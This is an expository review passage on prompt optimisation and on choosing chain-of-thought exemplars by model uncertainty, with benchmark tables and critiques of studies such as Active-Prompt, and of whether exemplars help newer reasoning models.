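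Prompt optimisation can still substantially change the scores of fairly recent models. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), one existing method, with GPT-5 proposing the changes, raised GPT-4.1's score from 55.4 to 66.6 percent on HotPotQA (questions that combine several texts), from 54.1 to 61.6 percent on a mathematics test, and from 71.1 to 85.5 percent on a test of specialised formulas.

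Other tests show hardly any benefit. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 runs, 49 percent scored below the unoptimised prompt, as would be expected if most runs changed nothing and noise alone put half of them below. On one task, however, all six methods raised the average score, the best from 68.0 to 74.8. That task required structured ratings in a particular data format, which the model could produce but did not use unless prompted to. The other three accepted ordinary prose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a model has an ability that it does not use by default. In those cases, an ordinary prompt also understates what the model can do.

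As a quick check for such cases, they propose writing 10 to 20 prompts, trying them on 20 questions, and going on only if the best beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This check is nearly useless if answers are scored only as right or wrong, because one question is worth 5 points and the best of 20 equally good prompts will usually pass. Their own searches used only 20 training questions, and scores on those questions exceeded test scores by up to 5.6 points.

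Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined about 20,000 individual changes that three optimisers had made to prompts, across five models including GPT-5.2. Adding exemplars was associated with higher scores on mathematics and lower scores on last-letter concatenation. The estimated 32-point advantage in mathematics cannot be a gain over the models' starting scores, which already averaged 97 percent. Either the exemplars repaired prompts that earlier changes had damaged, or the changes without exemplars lowered scores. Adding admonitions such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10-point loss in mathematics, mostly on MultiArith. These are only associations, since nobody assigned the changes at random, but they suggest that a prompt can get worse as an optimiser elaborates it. Gong and Wen also observe that prompts optimised for one test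 or model often fail on another.

An optimiser that sees the evaluation questions could raise the score by writing their answers into the prompt. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) forbids its optimising agent to include any evaluation question or answer, and tells it to check each new prompt for them. This prevents direct copying but not the upward bias from picking the highest-scoring prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with both problems by using three separate sets of questions, one to find failures and revise the prompt, one to choose among the revisions, and one to measure the result.

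## Choosing which questions to annotate by the model's uncertainty

A person can write exemplars for problems that the model can't yet solve, but an eight-exemplar prompt can include only a tiny fraction of the thousands of questions in a training set. Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which cases to label. When human labels are expensive, a program selects from a pool of unlabelled cases only those likely to be most informative, and a person labels them. These are often the cases about which the model is least sure, since it learns little from a label it could already predict. *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty* (2025) lists two less common forms, in which the model generates the cases to label or decides whether to have each case labelled as it arrives.

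In ordinary active learning, the model then trains on the new labels. The principle was not guaranteed to work for a frozen model, because the labelled cases only enter its prompt.

### Active-Prompt

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to exemplars with rationales. Their method, Active-Prompt, has four steps:

1. The model answers each of up to 1,000 unlabelled training questions $k$ times, with $k=10$ in the main experiments.
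2. A program scores how uncertain the model is about each question, based on the $k$ answers.
3. A person writes a rationale and an answer for the $n$ questions with the highest scores. For GSM8K, $n$ is 8. If too many questions tie, the program picks among them at random.
4. These $n$ exemplars go before every test question.

In the first step, the prompt contains the exemplars of Wei and colleagues, but using "Let's think step by step" instead gave the same final score on GSM8K. Choosing the questions takes 10,000 replies, compared with about 53,000 for the GSM8K test in the main experiments, which uses a vote over 40 samples on each of 1,319 questions.

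### Four measures of uncertainty

The simplest measure is disagreement, the number of distinct answers $h$ divided by the number of answers:

$$u=\frac{h}{k}$$

Entropy also takes into account how often each answer occurs. If $p_j$ is the share of the $k$ answers that equal the $j$-th distinct answer, then

$$u=-\sum_{j=1}^{h}p_j\ln p_j$$

With ten answers per question, the two measures can rank questions differently:

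| How the ten answers divide | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| All different | 1.0 | 2.30 |

Disagreement ranks the 8–1–1 question above the 5–5 question because it counts an answer given once as much as an answer given five times. Entropy ranks the 5–5 question higher. On a yes-or-no test, disagreement hardly works, since a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both score 0.2. For StrategyQA, Diao and colleagues therefore also considered how often each answer appeared.

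The third measure is the variance of the numerical answers. To stop large numbers from dominating, Diao and colleagues first divide each answer by the sum of the numbers in the question. A single stray answer can still dominate the variance. Suppose the numbers in a question add up to 50, and the model answers 40 nine times and 4,000 once. The variance is about 627. If the model instead gives ten different answers from 35 to 44, the variance is only 0.004, although its uncertainty is far greater.

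For the fourth measure, the model receives a question with its own answer and picks a rating from "very confident" to "wrong answer". One question asks how many years a tyre will last if it can rotate 10,440,000 times and a month's driving uses 145,000 rotations. The model divided the smaller number by the larger and answered 0.0139 years instead of 6. It chose "very confident" and added that it had found no error in the logic or the calculation. Diao and colleagues dropped this measure after it performed badly. They suspect that GPT-3 is generally overconfident, and the ratings cannot rank the questions if nearly every answer gets the top one.

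Their formula has another flaw. It selects the questions whose most probable rating has the lowest probability, which are those where the model is unsure how to rate its answer. If the model was confident that its answer was wrong, the question would count as certain.

*Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection* (2024) found a similar difference between sampling and self-assessment. Uncertain examples made better exemplars than certain ones in most cases when uncertainty was measured by repeated sampling, but there was no clear pattern when the model checked its own first answer.

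### The gain over random questions

Most of the experiments used Codex, in the version called code-davinci-002. Its GSM8K scores, in percent, were:

| Questions in the exemplars | Replies per test question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' | 1 | 63.1 |
| Wei and colleagues' | 40, with a vote | 78.0 |
| Random training questions | 40, with a vote | 78.6 |
| Highest variance | 40, with a vote | 75.2 |
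| Highest disagreement | 40, with a vote | 82.2 |
| Highest entropy | 40, with a vote | 83.4 |

Voting accounts for 15 of the 19 points between Active-Prompt's 82.2 percent on GSM8K and the 63.1 percent baseline. Random selection is the right baseline because the same person annotated the randomly chosen questions in the same way. Compared with random selection, choosing questions by disagreement gained 3.6 points and choosing by entropy gained 4.8, while choosing by variance lost 3.4. Diao and colleagues describe the three measures as about equally good, which is true on two easier arithmetic tests but not on GSM8K.

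If the marks under two prompts correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points here, so the gains are too large to be luck with the test questions. This does not rule out luck in drawing the random exemplars. Diao and colleagues give only one score for random selection, and another eight random questions might have done noticeably better or worse, as happened with Shum and colleagues' random draws.

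Across all eight tests, choosing questions by disagreement beat random selection by an average of 1.5 points, and choosing by entropy beat it by 2.1. Three of the arithmetic tests have no training questions and reuse the exemplars chosen for GSM8K, so the eight tests use only five separate selections.

With three different pools of 1,000 questions, the method scored 78.5, 78.5 and 78.4 percent on GSM8K, a smaller spread than even equally good prompts would usually show. However, these runs have no random-selection control, and their scores do not match the main Codex results. On text-davinci-003, accuracy rose as $k$ increased to 10 and then levelled off. With $k=1$, every question has the same disagreement, so the choice is random. The rise is therefore indirect evidence that uncertain questions work better as exemplars than random ones.

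### A score that depended on another model

The largest reported gain is on GSM8K, where text-davinci-002 scored 58.2 percent with voting alone and 73.2 percent with Active-Prompt. It scored 63.9 percent when the questions to annotate were chosen at random, so nearly 6 of the 15 points came from simply replacing the original exemplars with newly annotated GSM8K problems.

The other 9 points are hard to interpret, because text-davinci-002 did not choose the questions. A table on transfer between models lists the same 73.2 percent as the result with questions chosen by Codex. When text-davinci-002 chose its own questions and answered each test question once, its score rose only from 46.9 to 48.4 percent, which is within the noise. The gains on CommonsenseQA and last-letter concatenation were also about 1 point.

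The two experiments differ in which model chose the questions and in whether the answer was chosen by vote, but neither difference explains the gap well. Voting preserved the gain from Fu and colleagues' long exemplars but reduced the gain from Ye and Durrett's chosen rationales. Questions chosen by Codex were no better than self-chosen ones for text-davinci-003. A run with voting in which text-davinci-002 chose its own questions would resolve the question, but Diao and colleagues do not report one.

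### Uncertain questions or long ones

The questions that Codex answered inconsistently tend to need many steps. One of the eight chosen for GSM8K asks how much hay a farmer has left at the end of December, and its rationale has about eight calculations. Active-Prompt may therefore work partly by finding long problems, which Fu and colleagues did without running the model.

The scores are consistent with this. On Codex with one reply per question, Active-Prompt scored 67.0 percent on GSM8K, within a point of both Fu and colleagues' method of using the longest problems as exemplars and Shum and colleagues' search. With voting, the score for the longest problems fell between Active-Prompt's two scores. Diao and colleagues compared Active-Prompt directly with the longest problems on gpt-3.5-turbo. On GSM8K, Active-Prompt scored 77.1 percent and the longest problems 76.3, a difference of about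 ten questions. The gap was larger on SVAMP, where they scored 85.5 and 79.9 percent.

Diao and colleagues tried to rule out length as the explanation by expanding the rationales of Wei and colleagues to 155 words on average, about as long as their own. The GSM8K score of gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 74.2 to 69.4 percent. This shows that wordier rationales do not help, but adding words to a rationale does not increase the number of steps the problem needs. A better control would compare uncertain and certain questions with equally many steps. Even if uncertainty is mostly a stand-in for the number of steps, it has the practical advantage of working on questions that nobody has solved yet.

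### Changing the annotator or the model

Diao and colleagues tested how much the annotator matters by keeping the chosen GSM8K questions but using the solutions that come with the dataset. Codex scored 84.0 percent with these solutions and 82.2 percent with rationales that one of the researchers had written without trying to tune them. Changing the annotator therefore affected accuracy about half as much as changing the questions did.

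Diao and colleagues report that the results with both annotators were consistently better than the baselines, but this isn't true of last-letter concatenation. On that task, text-davinci-002 scored 58.3 and 57.5 percent with the two annotators' exemplars, compared with 65.5 percent for random questions and 67.7 percent in the main result. They don't explain the discrepancy. They also describe the exemplars for this task as two words long, but the ones they print have three.

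If uncertain questions help by filling gaps in a particular model's knowledge, a model should do best with the questions it chose itself. The GSM8K scores without voting, in percent, do not show this:

| Model taking the test | Original exemplars | Own choice | Another model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 (Codex) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.2 | 77.1 | 78.7 (Llama 2) |
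| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 54.8 | 56.9 | 58.9 (gpt-3.5-turbo) |

Two of the three models did slightly better with questions chosen by another model. Diao and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes from the task, so a free open model could select questions for an expensive one. The table has no control with randomly selected questions, and the scores are noisy. For what appears to be the same set-up with Llama 2, the paper reports 86.8 percent on SingleEq in one place and 83.2 percent in another, a difference as large as the gain from selecting questions by disagreement on Codex.

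### Replications on newer models

OpenAI has closed general access to code-davinci-002, so most researchers can't repeat the main experiments. Cai, Mensah-Boateng and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Adaptation*, instead reran Active-Prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They repeated the whole process three times for each test, from drawing the pool to writing the exemplars, and took a vote over six replies. The average scores in percent were:

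| Model | Questions | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | random | 81.5 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| | highest disagreement | 81.9 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| | highest entropy | 81.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | random | 93.6 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| | highest disagreement | 93.6 | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| | highest entropy | 93.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |

The gain on GSM8K almost disappeared. GPT-4o mini had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 Turbo started only 3 points above Codex and still gained at most 0.4 points. Either newer models depend less on which questions the exemplars contain, or the single random set in the original experiment was poor.

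On the two commonsense tests, choosing questions by the model's uncertainty gave higher scores than choosing them at random in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. When a second person wrote the rationales for GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing by entropy raised the score by 2.8 points on StrategyQA, 0.8 on CommonsenseQA and 0.2 on GSM8K. Cai and colleagues do not report how much the three runs differed, so each small gain is uncertain on its own, but the effect is probably real because the gains are consistent across models and annotators.

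A smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, mostly did better with the step-by-step instruction alone than with any of the exemplar sets.

### When uncertainty misleads

Diao and colleagues show that models are less accurate on questions with high uncertainty, and take this as support for their method. But the correlation shows only that uncertain questions are hard, not that a worked solution to one of them will help with others. Whether it helps depends on why the model's answers to that question disagreed.

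The hay problem is a promising case because each step is simple arithmetic. The model can probably do every step but sometimes loses track, and a careful solution shows how to keep track. In other cases, the uncertainty comes from a flaw in the question. One of the exemplars chosen for CommonsenseQA asks what happens soon after Christmas, with the options buying presents, summer, Easter, "see work" and Halloween. The expected answer is Easter. A GSM8K exemplar describes a client who pays "2/5 times more" than another client's 2,000 dollars. In the annotated solution, this means 2,800 dollars and the total is 18,400, but a reader who took it to mean 800 would get 12,400.

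An ambiguous question can still make a useful exemplar if test questions share its ambiguity, because it shows the model which interpretation the answer key uses. That may be one reason the gains persisted on CommonsenseQA, where the right answer is often a matter of convention. If the ambiguity is unique to the exemplar question, it takes up space in the prompt that a more useful exemplar could have filled.

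A model's answers can also vary because the task is too hard for it. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models with up to 30 billion weights on 24 classification and multiple-choice tasks, without rationales. Exemplars similar to the test question gave the best results, and those the model was most uncertain about gave the worst. Within the GPT family, the small models did better with the least uncertain exemplars, while the largest, with 20 billion weights, began to benefit from uncertain ones. These results may not carry over to Active-Prompt, because Margatina and colleagues measured uncertainty by how low a probability the model assigned to an example's text, and an easy question in unusual words can also get a low probability.

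Agreement between the answers can mislead too. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its disagreement score is the lowest possible and the question won't be chosen for annotation, although a correct solution might be what the model needs. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate a model's subjective uncertainty, which they estimate from the probabilities of its replies, from its objective uncertainty, the rate at which it fails. They were choosing questions for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, so their results apply to exemplars only by analogy. Selecting in advance the questions with the highest subjective uncertainty did about as well as random selection, and selecting the questions that the model failed most often did worse. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.3 percent after training on the hardest 30 percent of questions and 70.8 percent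 after training on a random 30 percent.

### Adding diversity

Active-Prompt scores each question separately, so it can select several versions of the same problem. Cai and colleagues give the example of two questions about the number of people on Earth. If the model is uncertain about one, it will be uncertain about the other, and a person will annotate both. Their method, Adaptive-Prompt, selects one question at a time. After a person annotates it, the model answers the remaining questions again with the new exemplar in its prompt, and it no longer shows uncertainty about the second population question.

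With a pool of 400 questions and ten answers to each, choosing eight exemplars this way takes nearly 32,000 replies instead of 4,000, and the annotator has to wait between rounds. Over six tests, the entropy version averaged 76.0 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 75.3 for Active-Prompt and 74.3 for randomly chosen questions. On GPT-4o mini, the averages were 86.9, 86.7 and 86.0 percent, respectively.

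Other methods select questions that differ in meaning. In *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) classify the half of the pool about which the model is less certain as hard. They group each hard example with other hard examples of similar meaning, then repeatedly pick the example whose group contains the most hard examples not yet covered by earlier picks. The method seldom picks outliers because their groups contain few other examples. For each test question, a program retrieves the five most similar of the 20 annotated examples.

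This method, AdaICL, averaged 67.1 percent on seven classification tests with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Random selection averaged 64.2 percent, and choosing the most uncertain examples averaged 62.7 percent. The last method fell behind random selection only because of TREC, a test of sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. It scored 35.9 percent there, compared with 49.3 percent for random selection and 52.0 percent for AdaICL. So on TREC, hard examples were useful only when they also represented many others. The exemplars in these seven tests had no rationales. On GSM8K, with larger open models, AdaICL scored about 4 points higher than a method that mixes confident and uncertain examples, but AdaICL drew the questions for annotation from the test itself.

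*INFORM* (2023) also selects chain-of-thought exemplars by entropy and, according to Cai and colleagues, adds a filter for diversity. *Verb-ICL* (2026) picks the examples that best cover the words in the pool, without using uncertainty.

Qian, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *APE*, built the idea into a tool for annotators but reported no scores. They point out that disagreement between sampled answers resembles an older technique, query by committee, in which several differently trained models vote on each case and a person labels the cases they disagree on. Their tool asks one model each yes-or-no question three times, at different temperatures. The three answers can only agree or split two to one, so the tool can separate uncertain questions from certain ones but cannot rank the uncertain ones.

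All of these methods except *Verb-ICL* need the model's output for every candidate, which *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes as a severe limit on their use. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) looked for a signal that takes less computation in the numbers a model computes internally while reading a prompt. They tried about 1,000 candidate exemplars per test, one at a time, on small Llama and Qwen models. Simple statistics of these internal values, such as their mean and variance, had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the resulting accuracy, on both GSM8K and classification tests. On a test of science questions, some exemplars gave lower accuracy than using none, and the statistics never identified the best one. Osman and colleagues recommend the model's uncertainty as a more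 reliable guide, though they did not test it.

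## Exemplars and models trained to reason

All of these ways of choosing exemplars rest on the assumption that a good set raises the score. That assumption was safe when models answered immediately unless the prompt led them to reason. Newer models usually reason unprompted, so if exemplars act as evidence about the task, these models should gain almost nothing from another signal to reason. Exemplars can still change the layout of an answer, and they can do harm.

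### A scoring error on GSM8K

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exemplars still help on GSM8K and MATH. The models included Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). All were instruction-tuned, because base models often repeated themselves or ignored instructions in preliminary tests. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box. The comparison is therefore between few-shot and zero-shot chain of thought.

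Exemplars at first seemed to help on GSM8K because of how the evaluation programs OpenCompass and Open-Instruct extract answers. Both take the last number in a reply as its answer. Without exemplars, a model often boxes its answer and then writes more. In one reply, the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12 and marked the reply wrong. With exemplars, replies tend to follow the exemplars' format, in which the answer is the last number.

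When Cheng and colleagues made the scoring program read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores. This first comparison is uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they used the corrected rule throughout their later comparisons.

They also masked parts of the exemplars to find out which parts had helped under the old rule. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the rationales too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Scores fell at each step. The closing phrase alone still helped, but with everything masked, scores returned to the level without exemplars. Under a rule that penalises the wrong layout, this shows that the exemplars taught the models where to put the answer, but not whether the exemplars also improved the reasoning.

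Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured how large such an error can get. Their exemplars were random GSM8K training problems, whose solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. They scored the same replies in two ways, by searching for the hash signs and by prompting the model to state its final answer as a single number. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

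| Exemplars | Search for hash signs | Ask the model for its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

The model appears to gain 78 points from more exemplars under the first rule, but it loses 2 under the second. With one exemplar, 96.5 percent of the replies contained no answer that the first rule could extract. Adding a sentence to the prompt describing the format raised the one-exemplar score under the same rule from 3.0 to 83.3 percent.

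### Exemplars under a corrected scoring rule

Cheng and colleagues then compared seven ways of selecting eight exemplars from the training data, including random choice, similarity to the test question, and Fu and colleagues' preference for long solutions. For nearly every model and method, the score was about the same as with no exemplars, or lower. The exceptions were small. On GSM8K, two models gained about 0.2 points (three questions) from four or six exemplars with long solutions. On MATH, nearly every exemplar set they tried lowered the scores of the 7- and 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models.

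Ordinary exemplars may be cruder than the reasoning these models already write, so Cheng and colleagues tested solutions by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that checks its own work, with remarks such as "Wait, let me make sure I read that correctly." Its solutions are so long that the researchers used at most four. The stronger models' solutions generally worked better than ordinary exemplars, and on MATH the largest Qwen2.5 model scored higher with six Qwen2.5-Max solutions than with none. In most other cases, the models did as well or better without exemplars. They also did not start checking their own work when shown DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

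Older and very small models still benefited from exemplars. Llama 2 and the first Qwen model, both from 2023 and with about 7 billion weights, improved significantly, as did Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights did best without exemplars, so training matters more here than size. Cheng and colleagues conclude that exemplars supply reasoning steps that the weaker models have difficulty producing on their own. They rule out layout as an explanation for the gain because they had corrected the scoring, but that holds only if the weaker models box their answers as reliably without exemplars as with them. The exemplars may also have been more effective than the instruction at getting these models to reason, without supplying any method.

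Pushkin and colleagues found a larger loss. The table gives their three models' GSM8K scores in percent. The two rows with exemplars show the best result over all numbers of exemplars and scoring rules.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Exemplars from the training data | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
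| Exemplars by the model itself | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The French company Mistral tuned its model Mathstral for mathematics. Mathstral scored 12 points lower with exemplars from the training data than with the step-by-step instruction, but less than a point lower with exemplars it had written itself after the same instruction. The harm therefore comes from the way people wrote the training solutions rather than from exemplars as such. Those solutions are terse, and a model that imitates them probably skips steps it would otherwise write out. Pushkin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that adapting to an unfamiliar style and format distracts the model from the problem. The score in Mathstral's official release was 77.1 percent, 9 points below what the model reached with one added sentence.

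They recommend testing models with the question alone. That would be a mistake for Llama, which scored 67.3 percent with the question alone and 14 points higher with the instruction. Llama sometimes states an answer first and then generates a justification for it. On a problem about mixing drinks, it began with "16 liters", calculated the correct total of 15, and then returned to its first answer. A model like this still needs to be prompted to reason first, although a one-sentence instruction does this about as well as exemplars do.

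### Do the models ignore exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the exemplars' rationales under the corrected rule. They replaced half or all of the words with "XXX", or shuffled all the words. In most settings, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models hardly changed. In 2022, by contrast, text-davinci-002 had scored lower with rationales about the wrong problem than with no rationales. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars and follow the instruction instead.

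The noise results show that these models don't need the content of the rationales. "Ignore" is too strong, though, as the paper's own error counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K demonstrate:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong with and without exemplars | 91 |
| Wrong only without exemplars | 92 |
| Wrong only with eight exemplars | 91 |
| Right both times | 1,045 |

The model got 183 questions wrong without exemplars and 182 with them, so its accuracy was 86 percent either way. But adding the exemplars changed whether the answer was correct on 183 questions, or 14 percent of the test. Under greedy decoding, the replies would have been the same both times if the exemplars had no effect. Almost any change to a prompt turns some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right, so these differences don't show that the model learned anything from the exemplars. At least one of the two prompts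 led to the correct answer on 93 percent of the questions.

These counts also limit how precisely one can say that exemplars make no difference. With 183 disagreements, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1 point. A true effect of 2 points in either direction could therefore look like a tie.

The other evidence that models ignore exemplars comes from attention maps. To compute the next token, a Transformer assigns a weight to each earlier token, and many units called heads do this in parallel in every layer. The maps show low weights on the exemplars. The main maps cover a single test question and a single head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Maps in the appendix cover all layers but average over the heads, which would hide a single head that puts high weight on the exemplars, such as the induction heads that Yin and Wang found. Low weights are also expected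 because each head's weights add up to 1 across the prompt, and long exemplars divide their share among many tokens. Early layers can also carry information from the exemplars into the tokens of the test question, where the last layer can use it without putting weight on the exemplars. The maps add little to the noise experiments, which measured the effect on accuracy directly.

### Conflicting results on reasoning models

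According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek evaluated its reasoning model without exemplars and warned that few-shot chain-of-thought prompts may lower the model's scores. The paper also reports that OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models on six sets of mathematics problems. Five were distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Exemplars or the instruction to think step by step raised accuracy in 72 percent of the comparisons. The table shows how many of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the distilled models answered correctly:

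| Distilled model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | One exemplar | Five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 14B | 2 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen 32B | 3 | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 8B | 11 | 1 | – | 7 |

Ge and colleagues write that one exemplar gave the best performance across all tests and models. Their only evidence is from the AIME test, where models answered at most four more questions correctly with one exemplar than with five, and the 7-billion-parameter model did equally well with one exemplar and with four.

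Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested distilled models, along with Qwen3 models. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and used DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to them as exemplars. Accuracy fell for every model. On AIME 2025, one exemplar lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 percent and three by up to 35 percent. On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, three exemplars lowered it by 4 to 8 percent.

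The baselines explain much of this conflict. Both teams tested the distilled Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights. Without exemplars, these scored 42.0 and 50.0 percent on AIME 2025 in Wang, Liang and colleagues' tests, but 6.7 percent each on AIME 2024 in Ge and colleagues' tests. The two exams contain different questions, but a gap this large almost certainly comes from the test set-up. Even with the best number of exemplars, the models scored only 23.3 and 36.7 percent in Ge and colleagues' tests, less than Wang, Liang and colleagues measured without any. Ge and colleagues' exemplars seem to have partly made up for a set-up in which the models barely worked.

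Several details support this reading. Ge and colleagues put each problem between the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:". On MATH, many of the resulting replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the models were often answering directly. On AIME, by contrast, the 32-billion-weight model wrote phrases such as "Wait" 414 times per question on average. Ge and colleagues capped these replies at 32,768 tokens, so the phrases appeared at least once every 79 tokens on average, which suggests that the model was stuck in a loop. With five exemplars, the count fell to 2.6 per question. On the easier tests, the cap was 2,048 tokens, which would cut off a rambling model before it reached an answer.

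The distilled Llama model was the only one of the five with a reasonable AIME score from the question alone. It was also the only one for which Ge and colleagues used the chat-style labels "User:" and "Assistant:". Five exemplars lowered its score on four of the six tests, including GSM8K, where it fell from 78.2 to 69.1 percent. These results are consistent with exemplars helping a reasoning model mainly when something else in the prompt keeps it from reasoning properly. Llama also differs from the Qwen models in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the results.

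### How a good solution can mislead

Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the harm to two failures. The model may copy steps from an exemplar that resembles the test question, or it may fail to adapt the exemplar's strategy. One test problem concerns a row of 16 chairs in which two neighbouring chairs may both be occupied, but three may not. The exemplar was about people who may not sit next to each other, and the model applied that stricter rule to the chairs.

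Their example of copying is less convincing. The test question asks about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use the digits 1 to 8. After reading an exemplar that splits these digits into two groups with sums of around 18, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18. Wang, Liang and colleagues call this a misapplied heuristic, but the conclusion is correct if each digit occurs once. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even because the total is, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but even the four smallest digits add up to 10, so the sums must be equal. The model may still have reached this step for the wrong reason, or overlooked that the last digit must be even.

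In their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model first compares the exemplar's question with the test question, then works out which techniques carry over, and finally solves the problem from those notes without seeing the exemplar's solution. A longer version, I2S+, also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning up to three times. The table compares the AIME 2025 scores of these methods with those of voting, in percent. Voting over 3 replies uses as many calls that include the question as I2S does, and voting over 32 uses roughly as many as I2S+.

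| Model | No exemplars | Insight-to-Solve | Vote over 3 | I2S+ | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

The remedy turns a loss into a gain, but voting without exemplars gains about as much. With 30 questions and five runs, the differences between methods are too small to rank them. The results are therefore weak evidence that the exemplars contribute anything, and the extra computation may explain the improvement.

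### Declines on an easy task

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that two reasoning models did worse with exemplars on a task that needs almost no mathematics. Models read the commentary of a football penalty shoot-out and name the winner under altered rules, such as one where a team scores by missing the net. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, the only reasoning models among the 14 tested, answered every question correctly without exemplars. With three exemplars, depending on the rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88 and 98 percent and Nemotron Ultra between 94 and 100.

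Two models declined from a perfect baseline, so the baseline can't be the problem. The two conditions used different questions, and Albright and colleagues drew those for the exemplar condition from the half that models had found harder. That affects the other twelve models, but it probably explains little of the decline in these two, since they had made no mistakes. Albright and colleagues are unsure of the cause and suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the format. They describe the exemplars only as correct question-and-answer pairs. If the exemplars contained no reasoning, they may have prompted the models to answer without it, as answer-only exemplars did with Flan-PaLM.

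A reasoning model can still gain from exemplars when the set-up is sound, as Chung and colleagues found when they gave 128 geometry solutions to Qwen3-14B. The results so far suggest that a handful of exemplars is more likely to hurt such a model than to help it, and that a large gain is a reason to check the baseline. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that the benefits of written reasoning are mainly confined to mathematical and logical problems. Exemplars may affect reasoning models differently on tests such as CommonsenseQA, where written reasoning sometimes lowered scores even in 2022.

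### Where exemplars still matter

Exemplars are still most clearly useful for base models, because these models have not been trained to respond to requests. In November 2026, the Russian company Yandex released a base model with 80 billion weights. Its report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), states that the quality and length of exemplars can substantially change a base model's reasoning score. On 500 problems from MATH, longer rationales generally raised the scores of Yandex's own and other base models.

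According to the report, exemplars can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so models were tested on those problems without them. The programming test LiveCodeBench appears in both parts of the report. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Base model | One exemplar with reasoning | No exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's model | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 50.4 | 51.9 |
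| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 50.4 | 34.7 |
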